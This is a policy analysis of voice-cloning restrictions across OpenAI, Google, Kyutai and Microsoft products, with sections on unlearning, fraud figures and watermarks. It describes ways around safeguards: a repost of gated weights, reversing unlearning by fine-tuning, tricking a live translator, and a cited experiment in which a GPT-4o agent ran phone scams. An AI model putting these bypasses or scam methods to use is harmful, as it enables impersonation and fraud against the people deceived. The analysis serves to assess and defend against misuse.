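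In 2024, OpenAI proposed two safeguards for any broad release: verification that the speaker is knowingly taking part, and a no-go list of prominent voices. The consent procedure provides a version of the first, but the guide mentions nothing like the second for either recorded or described voices. Recorded voices arguably haven't had a broad release, because OpenAI still approves each customer, but every API customer can make described voices. Described voices have no speaker to verify, so a no-go list would be the more useful safeguard for them.

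OpenAI has also relaxed a 2024 term that barred its early partners from building features that let individual users create their own voices. The current limit of 100 described voices "also applies when your application creates voices for its customers", so OpenAI now expects some businesses to offer such features. It won't know most of those end users and has to rely on the businesses to supervise them.

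### Google's presets and copies

Google also restricts its conversational service more than its text-to-speech models. On Firebase, its platform for app developers, Google tells Gemini Live API customers to choose a voice from a list, and the default is Puck. In October 2026, someone on Google's forum asked about custom voice support in Gemini 3.8 Live.

Custom voices are available in the related text-to-speech models, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS, which Google released on September 23, 2026. Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, says both models support voice design, which works from a description, and voice replication, which requires reference audio and consent audio. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation*, however, limits voice design to Flash TTS, the more expensive of the two.

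Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that replicating a voice requires a 30-second sample and that Google checks whether the consent recording matches the reference speaker. Every clip carries a SynthID watermark, and replicated voices also carry content credentials, an attached record of the file's origin. Google's guide doesn't explain how the consent check works.

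The guide also doesn't mention approval of individual customers, and Google DeepMind lists both models as generally available. If no approval is needed, the consent check has to stop nearly all misuse by itself, including misuse by people who use a clone of the victim's voice to read the consent statement. However, Loupia (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8* that Google excluded Europe from voice replication.

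Google has an older voice-copying feature, Chirp 3 Instant Custom Voice. The customer supplies a consent recording and a reference recording of up to 10 seconds each. The consent script is compulsory and matches OpenAI's except for the company's name. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* says little else about how Google prevents fraud. It mentions neither an allow-list of approved customers nor a check that both recordings come from one person, though Google may apply both without describing them there.

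The two features also differ in who stores the voice. Chirp 3 turns the recording into a voice cloning key, a string of text that the customer stores and sends with each request. Google doesn't limit how many keys a customer can create, and several devices can use the same key at once. An actor who withdraws consent would have to trust the customer to delete every copy, unless Google can block a key that it doesn't store. With Gemini's text-to-speech service, Google normally stores each voice for one year and allows up to 200 custom voices per project. Customers can choose a key instead, but it lasts only seven days.

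| Product | Ready-made voices | Voices from descriptions | Voices from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice with GPT-Live | 9 | No | No |
| GPT-Live-1 in the API | A wider menu | Up to 100 per organization | Up to 20 per organization, for approved customers |
| Gemini Live API | A preset list | Not listed | Not listed |
| Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech | 30 main voices and a large library | Up to 200 per project, shared with recorded voices | Up to 200 per project, with a consent recording |
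| Chirp 3 Instant Custom Voice | None | No | No limit on keys, with a consent recording |

Although the Live API has a preset list, developers can still build a Google-powered service that converses in a copied voice by using a cascade, in which a separate text-to-speech model reads the replies aloud. Google recommends Flash-Lite TTS for this step and tells developers to use one request per turn, with a preset, designed or replicated voice. Anyone assessing the risk of impersonation therefore has to consider everything a developer can combine. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*, adds that the new speech models are also reaching Google Vids and Gemini Notebook, so those need checking too.

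Another problem is that a large preset library can help customers find a soundalike of a well-known person, even if every voice came from a consenting actor. Loupia reports that Google's menu has grown from 30 voices to more than 2,000. Customers can filter them by accent, pitch, gender and persona, which is useful for a publisher that needs a Scottish narrator. But a customer with a recording of a film star could also compare it with every voice and choose the closest. Given how many actresses resembled Sky in the Arizona comparison, 2,000 voices are likely to include good matches for many well-known people.

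### Translation in the speaker's own voice

Live translation is the clearest case where users may want the model to copy the speaker's voice. At a family gathering with three languages, it helps if the grandmother's translated words still sound like her. If everyone is translated in the same preset voice, listeners can lose track of who is speaking. The team that translated church services with Gemini also liked that the translation kept the speaker's voice.

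This kind of copying can be safer than ordinary cloning because the customer has less control over the words. A cloning service lets the customer choose the text and the voice sample separately. A direct translator takes both from the same speech, copying the speaker's voice and translating what they have just said. To make a politician announce a surrender in German, a fraudster would first need a recording of that politician announcing one in another language.

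The protection lasts only while the translator renders each speaker's words in that speaker's own voice. A fraudster might play a clip of the politician and then start talking, hoping the model will translate the new words in the politician's voice. The voice drift the church team heard is a reason not to assume that a model always follows the current speaker closely. Testers can check this by switching speakers mid-sentence and measuring which voice comes out.

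Systems that store a voice lose the protection entirely. With Chirp 3, a key made from an American English recording can produce speech in German, French, Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. A developer could use it to produce a translated lecture in the lecturer's voice, but the service accepts any text, including things the lecturer never said. Google DeepMind recommends voice replication for dubbing. A dubbing studio needs to be able to change the text to correct translations and fit them to the picture, so it needs the same consent as any other cloning customer.

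Even a faithful translation tool raises a question about consent, because the person who turns it on may not be the person whose voice it copies. When a tourist uses it to translate a shopkeeper, only the tourist has agreed to the product's terms. One option is to copy only the voices of people who have recorded their consent beforehand and use presets for everyone else. A preset also reminds listeners that they are hearing an interpreter rather than the speaker. If the model mistranslates a word in the shopkeeper's own voice, listeners may think the shopkeeper made the mistake.

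OpenAI says GPT-Live can perform live translation, and in ChatGPT it does so in a preset voice. A product that offered both voice-preserving translation and ordinary conversation would need to treat a high similarity score with the user's voice as a success during translation, but the same score should stop the output during conversation. The most useful test would be to have a user end a long translation and then ask an ordinary question, because the model has just spent several minutes copying that user's voice and now has to answer in a different one.

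## Releasing model weights without voice cloning

OpenAI can revoke a custom voice because the voice stays on its servers. Its customer approvals, speaker checks and output voice classifier depend on the same arrangement. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these controls, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can edit a list of permitted voices or delete an output check without the developer finding out.

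Any restriction that still works after the download therefore has to be built into the files. The developer can leave out a part that cloning requires, as Kyutai and Microsoft have done. It could also retrain the model so that it no longer copies particular people's voices, which researchers have tried on a small scale.

### Withholding the voice encoder

In some text-to-speech models, a separate voice encoder *E* turns a voice sample *s* into a speaker embedding *e* = *E*(*s*). The speech model then draws its audio *a* from P(*a* | *t*, *e*), where *t* is the text. The encoder is needed only for new voices, because the speech model can use stored embeddings for voices that the developer has already processed.

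A developer can therefore publish the speech model with embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₖ for *k* approved voices and keep *E* private. Users get the model's full quality in those voices, even offline. But they can't clone a neighbor's voice, because without *E* they can't turn a recording of it into an embedding that works with the model.

Withholding the encoder is harder to get around than an output check, which users could delete, because anyone who wants to clone a voice has to supply the missing part. A skilled team might build a substitute, so cloning is still possible. Withholding the encoder mainly stops people who can follow installation instructions but can't train a neural network, probably including most fraudsters.

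### Kyutai's text-to-speech releases

Kyutai used this design in July 2025 for Kyutai TTS 1.6B, a text-to-speech model for voice assistants in English and French. The model copies the voice, intonation, mannerisms and recording quality of a 10-second sample. Kyutai withheld the encoder so that people's voices would be "only cloned consensually", and offered a library of hundreds of ready-made voices instead.

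Many of the voices come from speech datasets that researchers had already published. Others come from volunteers, who submitted 374 recordings between June 2025 and February 2026, of which 228 passed Kyutai's verification. Users who wanted to hear the model in their own voice had to donate it, and Kyutai publishes donated voices under a license that allows almost any use. A donor who later changes their mind has less recourse than an actor with a custom voice at OpenAI, because nobody can revoke an embedding that others have already downloaded.

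The library also includes Charles de Gaulle's voice, taken from his radio appeal of June 1940. According to a note beside the file, the recording is probably in the public domain because of its age. That may resolve the copyright question, but de Gaulle died in 1970 and never agreed to a synthetic voice. For some voices, "approved" means that Kyutai believes it is allowed to reuse the recording, a looser standard than the auditions and contracts used for ChatGPT's presets.

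Kyutai preferred this approach over watermarking the audio. It explains in its model card that users can easily switch off a watermark in an open model, and that in its early experiments, compressing and decompressing the audio removed every watermark that existing text-to-speech systems use.

Kyutai was less strict with a smaller English model that it published the same year, mainly for scientific comparisons. This model can clone a voice without a separate voice encoder. The user supplies a recording as the start of the output, and the model continues in the same voice, much as NVIDIA's PersonaPlex does. Kyutai reported a speaker similarity of 74.9% for the small model and 80.9% for the main one. It thought the small model "seems safe" to publish because existing models, such as another developer's CSM, were about as good at cloning.

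This argument has some force, since one more mediocre cloning tool adds little to what a fraudster can already get. But it would also have justified releasing the encoder for the main model, Kyutai TTS 1.6B, which scored lower than CSM for similarity. Kyutai's July 2025 comparison of several systems on English news articles gave CSM 82.5% and Kyutai TTS 1.6B 77.1%. The standard also loosens over time, because each release raises the quality of cloning that the next developer can cite as already available.

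Six months later, on January 13, 2026, Kyutai released Pocket TTS, a model that could clone any voice. Kyutai introduced it on its *Blog* as "A tiny TTS with any voice you like." With 100 million parameters, it is small enough to generate speech about six times faster than real time on a laptop CPU. It needs only five seconds of someone's speech to clone their voice, according to *Meet Pocket TTS* (Harvey, 2026).

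Kyutai published Pocket TTS in two versions, one that can clone voices and one that has only ready-made voices. To get the version with cloning, users have to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions that forbid copying a voice "without explicit and lawful consent". According to the documentation for a community adaptation, *phoonnx pocket tts*, each ready-made voice is a saved copy of the model's internal state after it has processed the speaker's audio. A saved state serves the same purpose as a stored embedding, so the version without cloning works much like Kyutai TTS 1.6B.

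The form gives Kyutai a way to contact people who download the model, and it may deter someone acting on a whim. It doesn't verify their identity, and Kyutai can't see what they do with the model afterward. Many people were willing to fill it in. In one snapshot of Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech* list, the version behind the form had about 32,600 recent downloads, compared with about 35,800 for the version without cloning, although these counts include automated downloads.

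Users can get the English cloning weights without filling in Kyutai's form. A third party, OpenEnsemble, reposted them so that its own users could install them "without the upstream access gate", according to its *pocket-tts* page. On that page, OpenEnsemble repeats the ban on cloning without consent and points out that Kyutai's license allows redistribution. The license therefore let people bypass the form. A stricter license would have given Kyutai grounds to demand the repost's removal, but Kyutai still couldn't have retrieved the copies that people had already made.

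The conditions are hard to enforce even on projects that Kyutai knows about. The *Pocket TTS* documentation lists software that other people have built with the model. One project lets players of the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* talk to its characters "with their original voice", and the listing doesn't mention whether the game's actors agreed. Another offers to clone any voice from 20 seconds of audio and then hold a live conversation in it. This second project is a cascade that ends in a cloned voice, and it runs on the user's own machine, where no company can interrupt it.

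### VibeVoice before and after its withdrawal

Kyutai later loosened its initial restriction, while Microsoft became more restrictive over time. On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a research model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers, using voices taken from voice prompts. A larger version followed the next day.

Microsoft deleted the larger model and the project's code on September 4, ten days after the first release, according to a community backup also called *VibeVoice* (2025). The next day, Microsoft explained in the log of its own *VibeVoice* (2025) that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it didn't describe the misuse.

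Microsoft initially said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It could not achieve that by changing its own pages, because the person behind the backup had copied the code about two days before the deletion and had also saved the models. By September 6, the backup included a promise of unofficial software for training VibeVoice further. In its current notice, Microsoft has dropped the condition and says only that it removed the code.

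Because Microsoft had published the weights, it could only make the model harder to find, whereas a company with the same problem on a hosted service could close the offending accounts or turn off voice prompts for everyone the same day.

Microsoft took account of this in its next release, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, published on December 3, 2025. The model starts to speak about 300 milliseconds after it receives text, and users can't give it a recording. Microsoft provides the voice prompts already processed, and asked anyone who needed a different voice to contact its team. According to a copy of the *VibeVoice* model card, Microsoft also left out the acoustic tokenizer, which converts a recording into a form the model can use, "to avoid users creating embedding on their own". The card also lists a spoken disclaimer and a watermark in the generated audio.

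Microsoft said the processed prompts were meant to reduce the risk of deepfakes and produce the first sound quickly. As with PersonaPlex, preparing a voice in advance saves time anyway, so the restriction has very little downside for a voice assistant. Later that month, Microsoft added experimental voices in nine languages and 11 more English voices.

Many developers seem content with preset voices. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection listed about 649,000 recent downloads for the real-time model and 35,100 for the 1.5B model from August 2025, which accepts voice prompts. Withholding the tokenizer didn't stop people from using the real-time model, but the difference in downloads doesn't measure how many people can do without cloning, because the real-time model is also smaller and faster.

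The 2025 withdrawal was also only partial. Microsoft had removed the code for running the 1.5B model, but the weights were still on its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page in August 2026. A copy of the project's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, links to those weights and marks the larger model "Disabled". An account outside Microsoft offered the larger model, and that account's VibeVoice page includes instructions for cloning a voice.

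| Release | Cloning from a user's recording | What people could get in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | No, encoder withheld | The model and its voice library |
| Kyutai's smaller English model | Yes, by continuing the recording | The full model |
| Pocket TTS | Yes, in the version behind a form | Both versions, and a repost without the form |
| VibeVoice-1.5B | Yes | Weights from Microsoft, code from others |
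| VibeVoice-Large | Yes | Copies outside Microsoft's account |
| VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B | No, tokenizer withheld | The model and its ready-made voices |

The original restriction seems to have held only for the two models in the table with a missing part. Microsoft's deletion and Kyutai's form were each too late or too weak to control a complete model.

### Training a model to forget a voice

Omitting the encoder prevents both harmless and harmful cloning. A developer that wants to publish a complete cloning model could instead try to change the weights so that the model can't clone particular people's voices, an approach researchers call machine unlearning.

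Deleting people's recordings from the training data and retraining the model does not prevent zero-shot cloning of their voices. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on VoiceBox, a model that can copy a speaker from a three-second sample, by training a new model without the recordings of ten speakers. When the new model received samples of the ten, the similarity between the samples and its speech averaged 0.687, compared with 0.708 for the original model. The new model could still copy them from a sample, as it could any speaker absent from its training data.

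The model therefore has to learn to do something different when it receives a protected person's sample. Let P be the original model and P′ the retrained one. The aim is

P′(*a* | *t*, *s*) ≈ P(*a* | *t*) if *s* comes from a protected person, and

P′(*a* | *t*, *s*) ≈ P(*a* | *t*, *s*) if it comes from anyone else.

In other words, the retrained model should ignore a protected person's sample and follow everybody else's.

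The researchers' best method, teacher-guided unlearning, uses the original model as a teacher. They give the teacher a text without a voice sample, so it reads the text in a made-up voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. They then give a copy of the model the same text together with a protected person's sample, and train it to produce what the teacher produced. For everyone else, they continue the ordinary training. The copy learns by reducing the combined error

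*L* = 0.2 *L*(others) + 0.8 *L*(protected),

where each term is the model's average error on that group's recordings.

The made-up voice changes every time by design. If the model always disguised a protected person's voice in the same way, such as by raising the pitch, someone could reverse the change and recover the original.

The researchers compared the results with those of other methods, including one that pushed the model's output for protected speakers as far as possible from the original model's.

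| Version of VoiceBox | Similarity to the ten protected speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word error rate for protected speakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Trained again without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushed away from the original output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Teacher-guided unlearning cut voice similarity to the ten protected speakers by 76%, and to other speakers by less than 3%. The model trained to diverge from its original output had almost as little similarity to the protected speakers, but mostly because it produced noise instead of speech.

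For comparison, Kim and colleagues measured real recordings on the same scale. Pairs from the same speaker averaged 0.66 and pairs from different speakers averaged 0.09, with the middle half of the different-speaker pairs between 0.02 and 0.17. The score of 0.169 is near the top of that normal range for two strangers. A panel of 25 listeners also heard little likeness to the protected speakers. Their average similarity rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, dropped from 4.44 to 1.28.

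The retrained model also imitated people who merely sound like a protected person almost as well as the original model did. For samples from other speakers whose similarity to a protected speaker was above 0.40, its output had an average similarity to the sample of 0.622, compared with 0.637 for the original. If this held more widely, a developer could protect a film star without making a similar-sounding actress's own voice unusable, which a strict no-go list might do. But with thousands of protected people instead of ten, many more voices would resemble a protected one.

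Teacher-guided unlearning gave less encouraging results in a later test on another cloning model, F5-TTS. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) found that it reduced similarity to ten protected speakers only from 0.657 to 0.510, and also reduced similarity to other speakers from 0.678 to 0.549. Training took 430 hours on two graphics processors. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because the researchers were testing a competitor to their own method, had to adapt the code to a different model and used a different network to score similarity. Still, they give developers reason not to assume that the 2025 result will carry over to their own models.

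Lee and colleagues' alternative, TruS, needs no training. It changes the model's internal activity while the model is generating speech. TruS takes the activity that a protected person's sample produces, subtracts the average for 30 other speakers, and scales the difference to length 1. The result is a direction *S* that represents what is distinctive about the person's voice. At selected points in the network, TruS then replaces the activity *X* with

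*X* − 1.2 (*X*·*S*) *S*.

A factor of 1 would remove the part of *X* that lies along *S*, and a factor of 1.2 subtracts slightly more. One recording of the person is enough, even if the model's training data did not include them.

For ten such people, TruS lowered similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, while the word error rate rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. The drop in similarity is fairly modest, and without a listening test it's hard to know whether these people's friends would still recognize their voices.

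TruS also does little to prevent voice cloning with published weights, because it is an extra step that users can leave out. A hosted service could run it, but would first have to detect that a sample belongs to a protected person, and could then refuse the request instead.

### Forgetting people and losing the ability to clone

After teacher-guided unlearning, VoiceBox could still clone voices. It copied the test's "other speakers", who weren't in its training data, nearly as well as before. Like the no-go list that OpenAI proposed in 2024, unlearning protects only the people on a list, but here the list is built into the weights and so is included in every copy of them.

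To get onto such a list, a person who doesn't want a company to copy their voice would have to send the company recordings of it. The speakers in the main experiment had an average of 20 minutes of audio each, and the researchers used about 15 of those minutes for training. The person would also have to send the recordings before the release, because a later request can't change copies that people have already downloaded. A politician's staff might track upcoming speech models closely enough to do this in time, but a schoolteacher has no reason to track them.

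Someone with the weights can also try to reverse the unlearning. Kim and colleagues tested this by training the altered model on recordings of the ten protected speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per speaker, similarity to them returned to 0.735, slightly above the original model's score, although the model became much worse at copying anyone else. With one minute per speaker, similarity stayed at 0.162. The researchers argue that an attacker with 15 minutes of audio could train an ordinary text-to-speech model on it anyway. The protection would therefore most help people with only a few short clips online, and least help public figures, who are the most likely to be on the list.

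A developer that wants to publish a model with only preset voices would need to reverse the method so that the model ignores every sample except the approved ones. Neither paper tried this. It might be easier to train, since the model would no longer have to distinguish ten people from everyone else. But it could also be easier to undo, because an attacker who wants to restore cloning in general can train on other people's speech and doesn't need recordings of the eventual victim. NVIDIA's researchers trained Moshi to follow voice prompts in much the same way.

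## What the restriction prevents and what it costs

Restricting a product to preset voices may stop that product from copying a particular person's voice, and the evidence for this is fairly good. It doesn't make cloning unavailable, since anyone willing to download a model can now clone a voice. There is weaker evidence that the restriction reduces impersonation across society, and weaker evidence still that it stops people from deceiving others with synthetic speech.

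### Protecting a particular person

The restriction probably works in ChatGPT, judging by the red teaming of GPT-Live, but OpenAI has published no failure rate. A scammer who wants to impersonate a woman's grandson on the phone is unlikely to get his voice from ChatGPT. The API offers less assurance because approved customers can use copied voices there.

A cloned voice can harm the person it imitates even if nobody loses money, so financial losses are a poor measure of this benefit. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by the director of technology policy at the nonprofit Consumer Reports, describes a case at a Maryland high school. After the principal raised concerns about the athletic director's performance, the athletic director reportedly used a cloning tool to fake a recording of the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. A preset voice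 would have been useless because listeners had to believe the principal was speaking. The forgery didn't require a live conversation, only a tool that reads typed text aloud.

### What the fraud figures count

Arguments about the effect on society usually start from official figures on imposter scams, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received more than 1 million consumer reports of these scams in 2025, and reported losses rose by nearly 20% to $3.5 billion. The FTC said in a later release that losses had nearly tripled since 2020.

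Neither release separates cloned voices from other methods. The scams reached people by text, phone, email, social media and search results, and a criminal on the phone may have used their own voice. Reports of government impersonation rose 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no speech.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, comes closer. It lists 22,364 complaints with some reported link to AI. The table compares the losses in those complaints with all reported losses.

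| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses with a reported AI link | AI-linked share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All types, including others | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

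The FBI's total for AI-linked losses can include scams that used chatbot-written emails or fake dating profiles, as well as cloned voices. Its nearest figure for voice cloning is just over $5 million lost to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative or friend in trouble. That is about 0.6% of the AI-linked total.

The true loss from cloning could be far higher. The FBI thinks many investment victims don't realize that AI played a part, and some of the AI-linked investment schemes used synthetic voices of celebrities and chief executives. Listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues often couldn't recognize a clone, so victims can't be relied on to report one. Victims may also report cloning that didn't happen, as when a parent who has read about it hears an accomplice sob convincingly down a bad line.

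Deloitte's forecast of fraud losses also covers fake videos and documents as well as voices. Deloitte predicted that AI deepfakes could enable up to $40 billion a year in American fraud losses by 2027. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, quotes the prediction in letters published by the Joint Economic Committee of Congress (2026).

The figures don't allow a before-and-after comparison either. The FBI's three-year tables for victims aged 60 and over have no AI category before 2025. Even with a longer series, a researcher trying to work out what OpenAI's restriction had prevented would need to know which tool each criminal used and which they would have used without the restriction. The statistics therefore don't yet show whether preset voices have reduced impersonation across society.

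### Six companies that sell cloning

The evidence is better on whether a fraudster could easily switch to another product. In March 2025, Consumer Reports reviewed six companies that offered free or low-cost voice cloning. Its announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, names them as Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each product, using publicly available audio.

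They easily cloned voices with ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. According to Brookman, these four asked customers only to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning harder by requiring a specific spoken phrase. Four of the companies, including Descript, let people open an account with only a name, an email address or both, so an investigator would have had little information for tracing a fraudulent recording to the person who made it.

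Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole industry, but a fraudster needs only one careless company. Hassan's letters also cite a 2024 investigation of eight cloning platforms by the news outlet Proof, which found that most made little or no attempt to check consent.

Biometric Update reported that ElevenLabs answered the review with a list of safeguards, including customer screening, a voice-based test for users and a system that blocks clones of hundreds of public figures. The blocking system is much like the no-go list OpenAI proposed in 2024.

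In April 2026, Senator Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). She asked ElevenLabs how it verifies consent, how many users it has banned for fraud and what share of attempts to clone a blocked voice it stops in real time. The last figure would be especially useful, because a list of protected voices is little evidence of protection unless someone measures how often people get past it.

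In July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. By then, Speechify gave speakers a script to read, but the *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that it didn't check whether the recording matched the script. Testers cloned the voices of both a private person and a public figure who hadn't licensed their voice. They also made a copy of Joe Biden's voice repeat the message from the 2024 robocalls to New Hampshire voters. These are allegations by a group that wants regulators to act, though the finding about the script is easy to check.

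Speechify tightened its consent rules two months later, so someone would have to repeat the test on each of its products to find out how much has changed.

### Whether one developer's restraint matters

The review supports an obvious objection to preset voices, which is that a criminal turned away by one company will use another. Let *c* be the share of voice-cloning scams that criminals would run on a particular product if it allowed cloning. Let *d* be the share of those scams that would go ahead with another tool if it didn't. The restriction then prevents a share

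*c*(1 − *d*)

of all such scams. If *c* were 20% and *d* were 95%, to use made-up numbers, it would prevent 1% of them. If *d* were 50%, it would prevent 10%.

For professional gangs, *d* is probably close to 1, because they can afford subscriptions and have time to try several services, and some can run a downloaded model. The 2025 review suggests that even an amateur unwilling to make much effort only had to provide an email address and tick a box.

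However, the formula assumes a fixed number of scams, and a popular product could lead to new ones. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 150 million weekly voice users tried a malicious imitation, there would be 1,500 attempts a week. Many would be impulsive, such as a student mocking a teacher or someone harassing a former partner, and these people may not bother to look for a specialist service. The restriction is likely to do the most good by preventing these impulsive attempts, although little of that benefit would appear in fraud statistics.

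Brookman told the senators that scammers mostly use commercial AI tools, many of them free or very cheap, rather than building their own. If so, making commercial tools harder to misuse should stop some scammers. But others could easily switch to a competitor's free tool, so this supports rules that bind every company more strongly than it supports restraint by one.

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports review, gave a similar answer to the objection. She told the journalist Thomas Claburn that open-source cloning software complicates matters, but that she still thought it worthwhile to push American companies to do better.

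Criminals can already hold live conversations in a copied voice without products like GPT-Live, using software that changes a caller's voice as they speak. This lets them answer a victim's questions, which a prepared recording can't do. Security researchers at NCC Group, whom Hassan quotes, found in 2025 that the necessary tools were "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means."

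That method still needs a person on every call, whereas a conversational model with open cloning would let one criminal run hundreds of calls at once. OpenAI's restriction withholds a particularly polished tool for this, but anyone can download PersonaPlex. Its voice drifts badly over ten minutes, but a scam call in which a supposed grandson says he is in jail can be much shorter. The benefit of withholding live cloning will shrink as public models improve.

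A developer may also have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the total number of scams. A locksmith who suspects a customer of planning a burglary shouldn't copy the key, even if the shop next door will. Refusing also matters to someone who cares only about results, because if every locksmith reasons that the house will be burgled either way, burglars can easily find one to copy a key. The same applies to scammers and voice-cloning companies. Descript and Resemble AI had consent checks in 2025, which makes it harder for competitors to claim that such checks are impractical.

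The responsibility could be legal as well as moral. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify should answer for its own design choices, and that the federal law protecting websites from liability for what their users post doesn't cover audio that Speechify generates. If regulators or courts agree, pointing out that users could have used another tool will be a weak defense.

### Scams that work in a preset voice

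Restricting users to preset voices does almost nothing to stop criminals from impersonating an institution. Few people know what anyone in their bank's fraud department sounds like, so a criminal can use any calm, competent voice, including a preset voice designed to make an assistant sound warm.

According to the FTC, people lost nearly $1 billion in 2025 to criminals posing as businesses and about $920 million to those posing as government agencies, together more than half of the $3.5 billion total. In some of the costliest cases, a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, led the victim to move money to "protect" it. According to Hassan's letters, scammers have already used AI-generated voices to pose as staff of banks, utilities and government agencies.

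Testers gave Speechify's preset voices messages impersonating a parcel service, the tax authorities, an employer and a grandchild under arrest, and the product read all of them aloud. A cloned voice might have made the grandchild's message more convincing, but it would not have improved the parcel service's.

Romance scams often don't need a clone either, because the victim has never met the supposed lover and doesn't know how they should sound. In a letter to ElevenLabs, Hassan cited the company's "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", including one it markets as "the sophisticated charmer". A criminal could use such a voice without copying anyone's.

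Even a scam that impersonates a relative may need the relative's voice only briefly. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes a call to Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, from his tearful "son", who was supposedly in jail after a car accident. A man posing as the son's attorney then took over and asked for money. Schildhorn heard from his real son before sending any. A mother in Minnesota told Consumer Reports that she heard her daughter crying hysterically before an "officer" took over. In both cases, a preset voice could have played the attorney or officer, who did most of the talking.

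An early experiment, reported in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024), showed that a conversational model could carry out the practical steps of such frauds. The researchers connected GPT-4o to a web browser and gave it short instructions for each of five scams, while one of them played a gullible victim. The agent succeeded in 36% of attempts, with five attempts at each scam, at an average cost of under $0.75 per success. None of the scams required a particular person's voice. The experiment didn't test whether the agent could persuade a suspicious victim, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the success rate doesn't show what current models can do.

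Developers need other protections against these scams. Consumer Reports recommends software that blocks phrases common in fraud, but real banks also call people about unusual activity on their accounts, so a filter that looks only at words will often be wrong. Knowing who the developer's customer is should help more, because calls about account security are normal for a regional bank but suspicious from an anonymous account used to impersonate three different banks in one afternoon.

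The law is also more developed for impersonation of businesses and government agencies than for voice cloning of individuals. Under a rule finalized in 2024, the FTC can seek refunds and penalties from people who impersonate businesses or agencies. It has brought a dozen cases and obtained over $70 million for consumers, compared with nearly $2 billion lost to such scams in 2025 alone. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition asking the agency to resume work on a similar rule about impersonating individuals.

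### What a watermark adds after a call

A watermark is a pattern in the sound that software can detect but listeners shouldn't notice. It marks audio as synthetic no matter whose voice it is, so it can help with scams that use preset voices as well as cloned ones. OpenAI added SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, to supported GPT-Live audio on July 31, 2026. People can check an audio file with OpenAI's public tool, and organizations can build the same check into their own software.

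A bank investigating a disputed transfer could learn that GPT-Live generated the voice that authorized it. A school that receives a recording of its principal could check it before suspending anyone. After a positive result, investigators would also know which company to ask for account records. They wouldn't know which of that company's customers made the call or whether it was dishonest, since calls from a restaurant's legitimate booking agent would carry the same mark.

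A negative result is much less informative. OpenAI's tool checks for OpenAI's signals, so a clone made with a downloaded model could pass as unmarked audio. If GPT-Live produced 5% of the synthetic recordings that a bank receives, the tool would find nothing in the other 95%, even if it never missed a watermark. It could also miss a watermark because the audio was damaged. Phone networks compress speech, and compression removed the watermarks that Kyutai tested. OpenAI's announcement gives no detection rate for SynthID after a phone call.

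During the call, the watermark is almost no help to the victim. They would have to suspect the caller, record the conversation and upload it while someone insists that a grandson will spend the night in jail unless they pay. Asking the caller to wait and phoning the grandson is quicker. A carrier or phone maker could try to automate the check and display a warning, but it would need access to the call audio and a detector that works on short, compressed speech.

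Tracing can also come too late to prevent harm to others. By May 2024, the consultant behind the Biden robocalls faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine, but New Hampshire had already held its primary in January.

### Who goes without

The restriction most clearly harms people who have lost their speech and want their own voice back. In a pilot of OpenAI's Voice Engine, doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, recreated the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor. They used a video she had recorded for a school project, which was enough because the model needed only 15 seconds of audio.

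That patient may be unable to make the consent recording that OpenAI currently requires for custom voices, because it involves reading a set sentence aloud. People with a progressive illness could record the sentence while they can still speak, if somebody tells them in time. For others, OpenAI would need a different way to establish consent, such as confirmation through a hospital, and would have to make sure that fraudsters couldn't use it.

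A preset-only rule in ChatGPT does such a patient relatively little harm, since she needs a device that speaks her own words, not an assistant that answers her. OpenAI's decision not to release Voice Engine widely mattered more. The argument from substitutes applies to her too, because she could go to another cloning company. But switching may be harder for her than for a fraudster, who only needs a voice that is convincing for a minute on a bad phone line. She needs one that works every day for years, from a company she trusts with her recordings.

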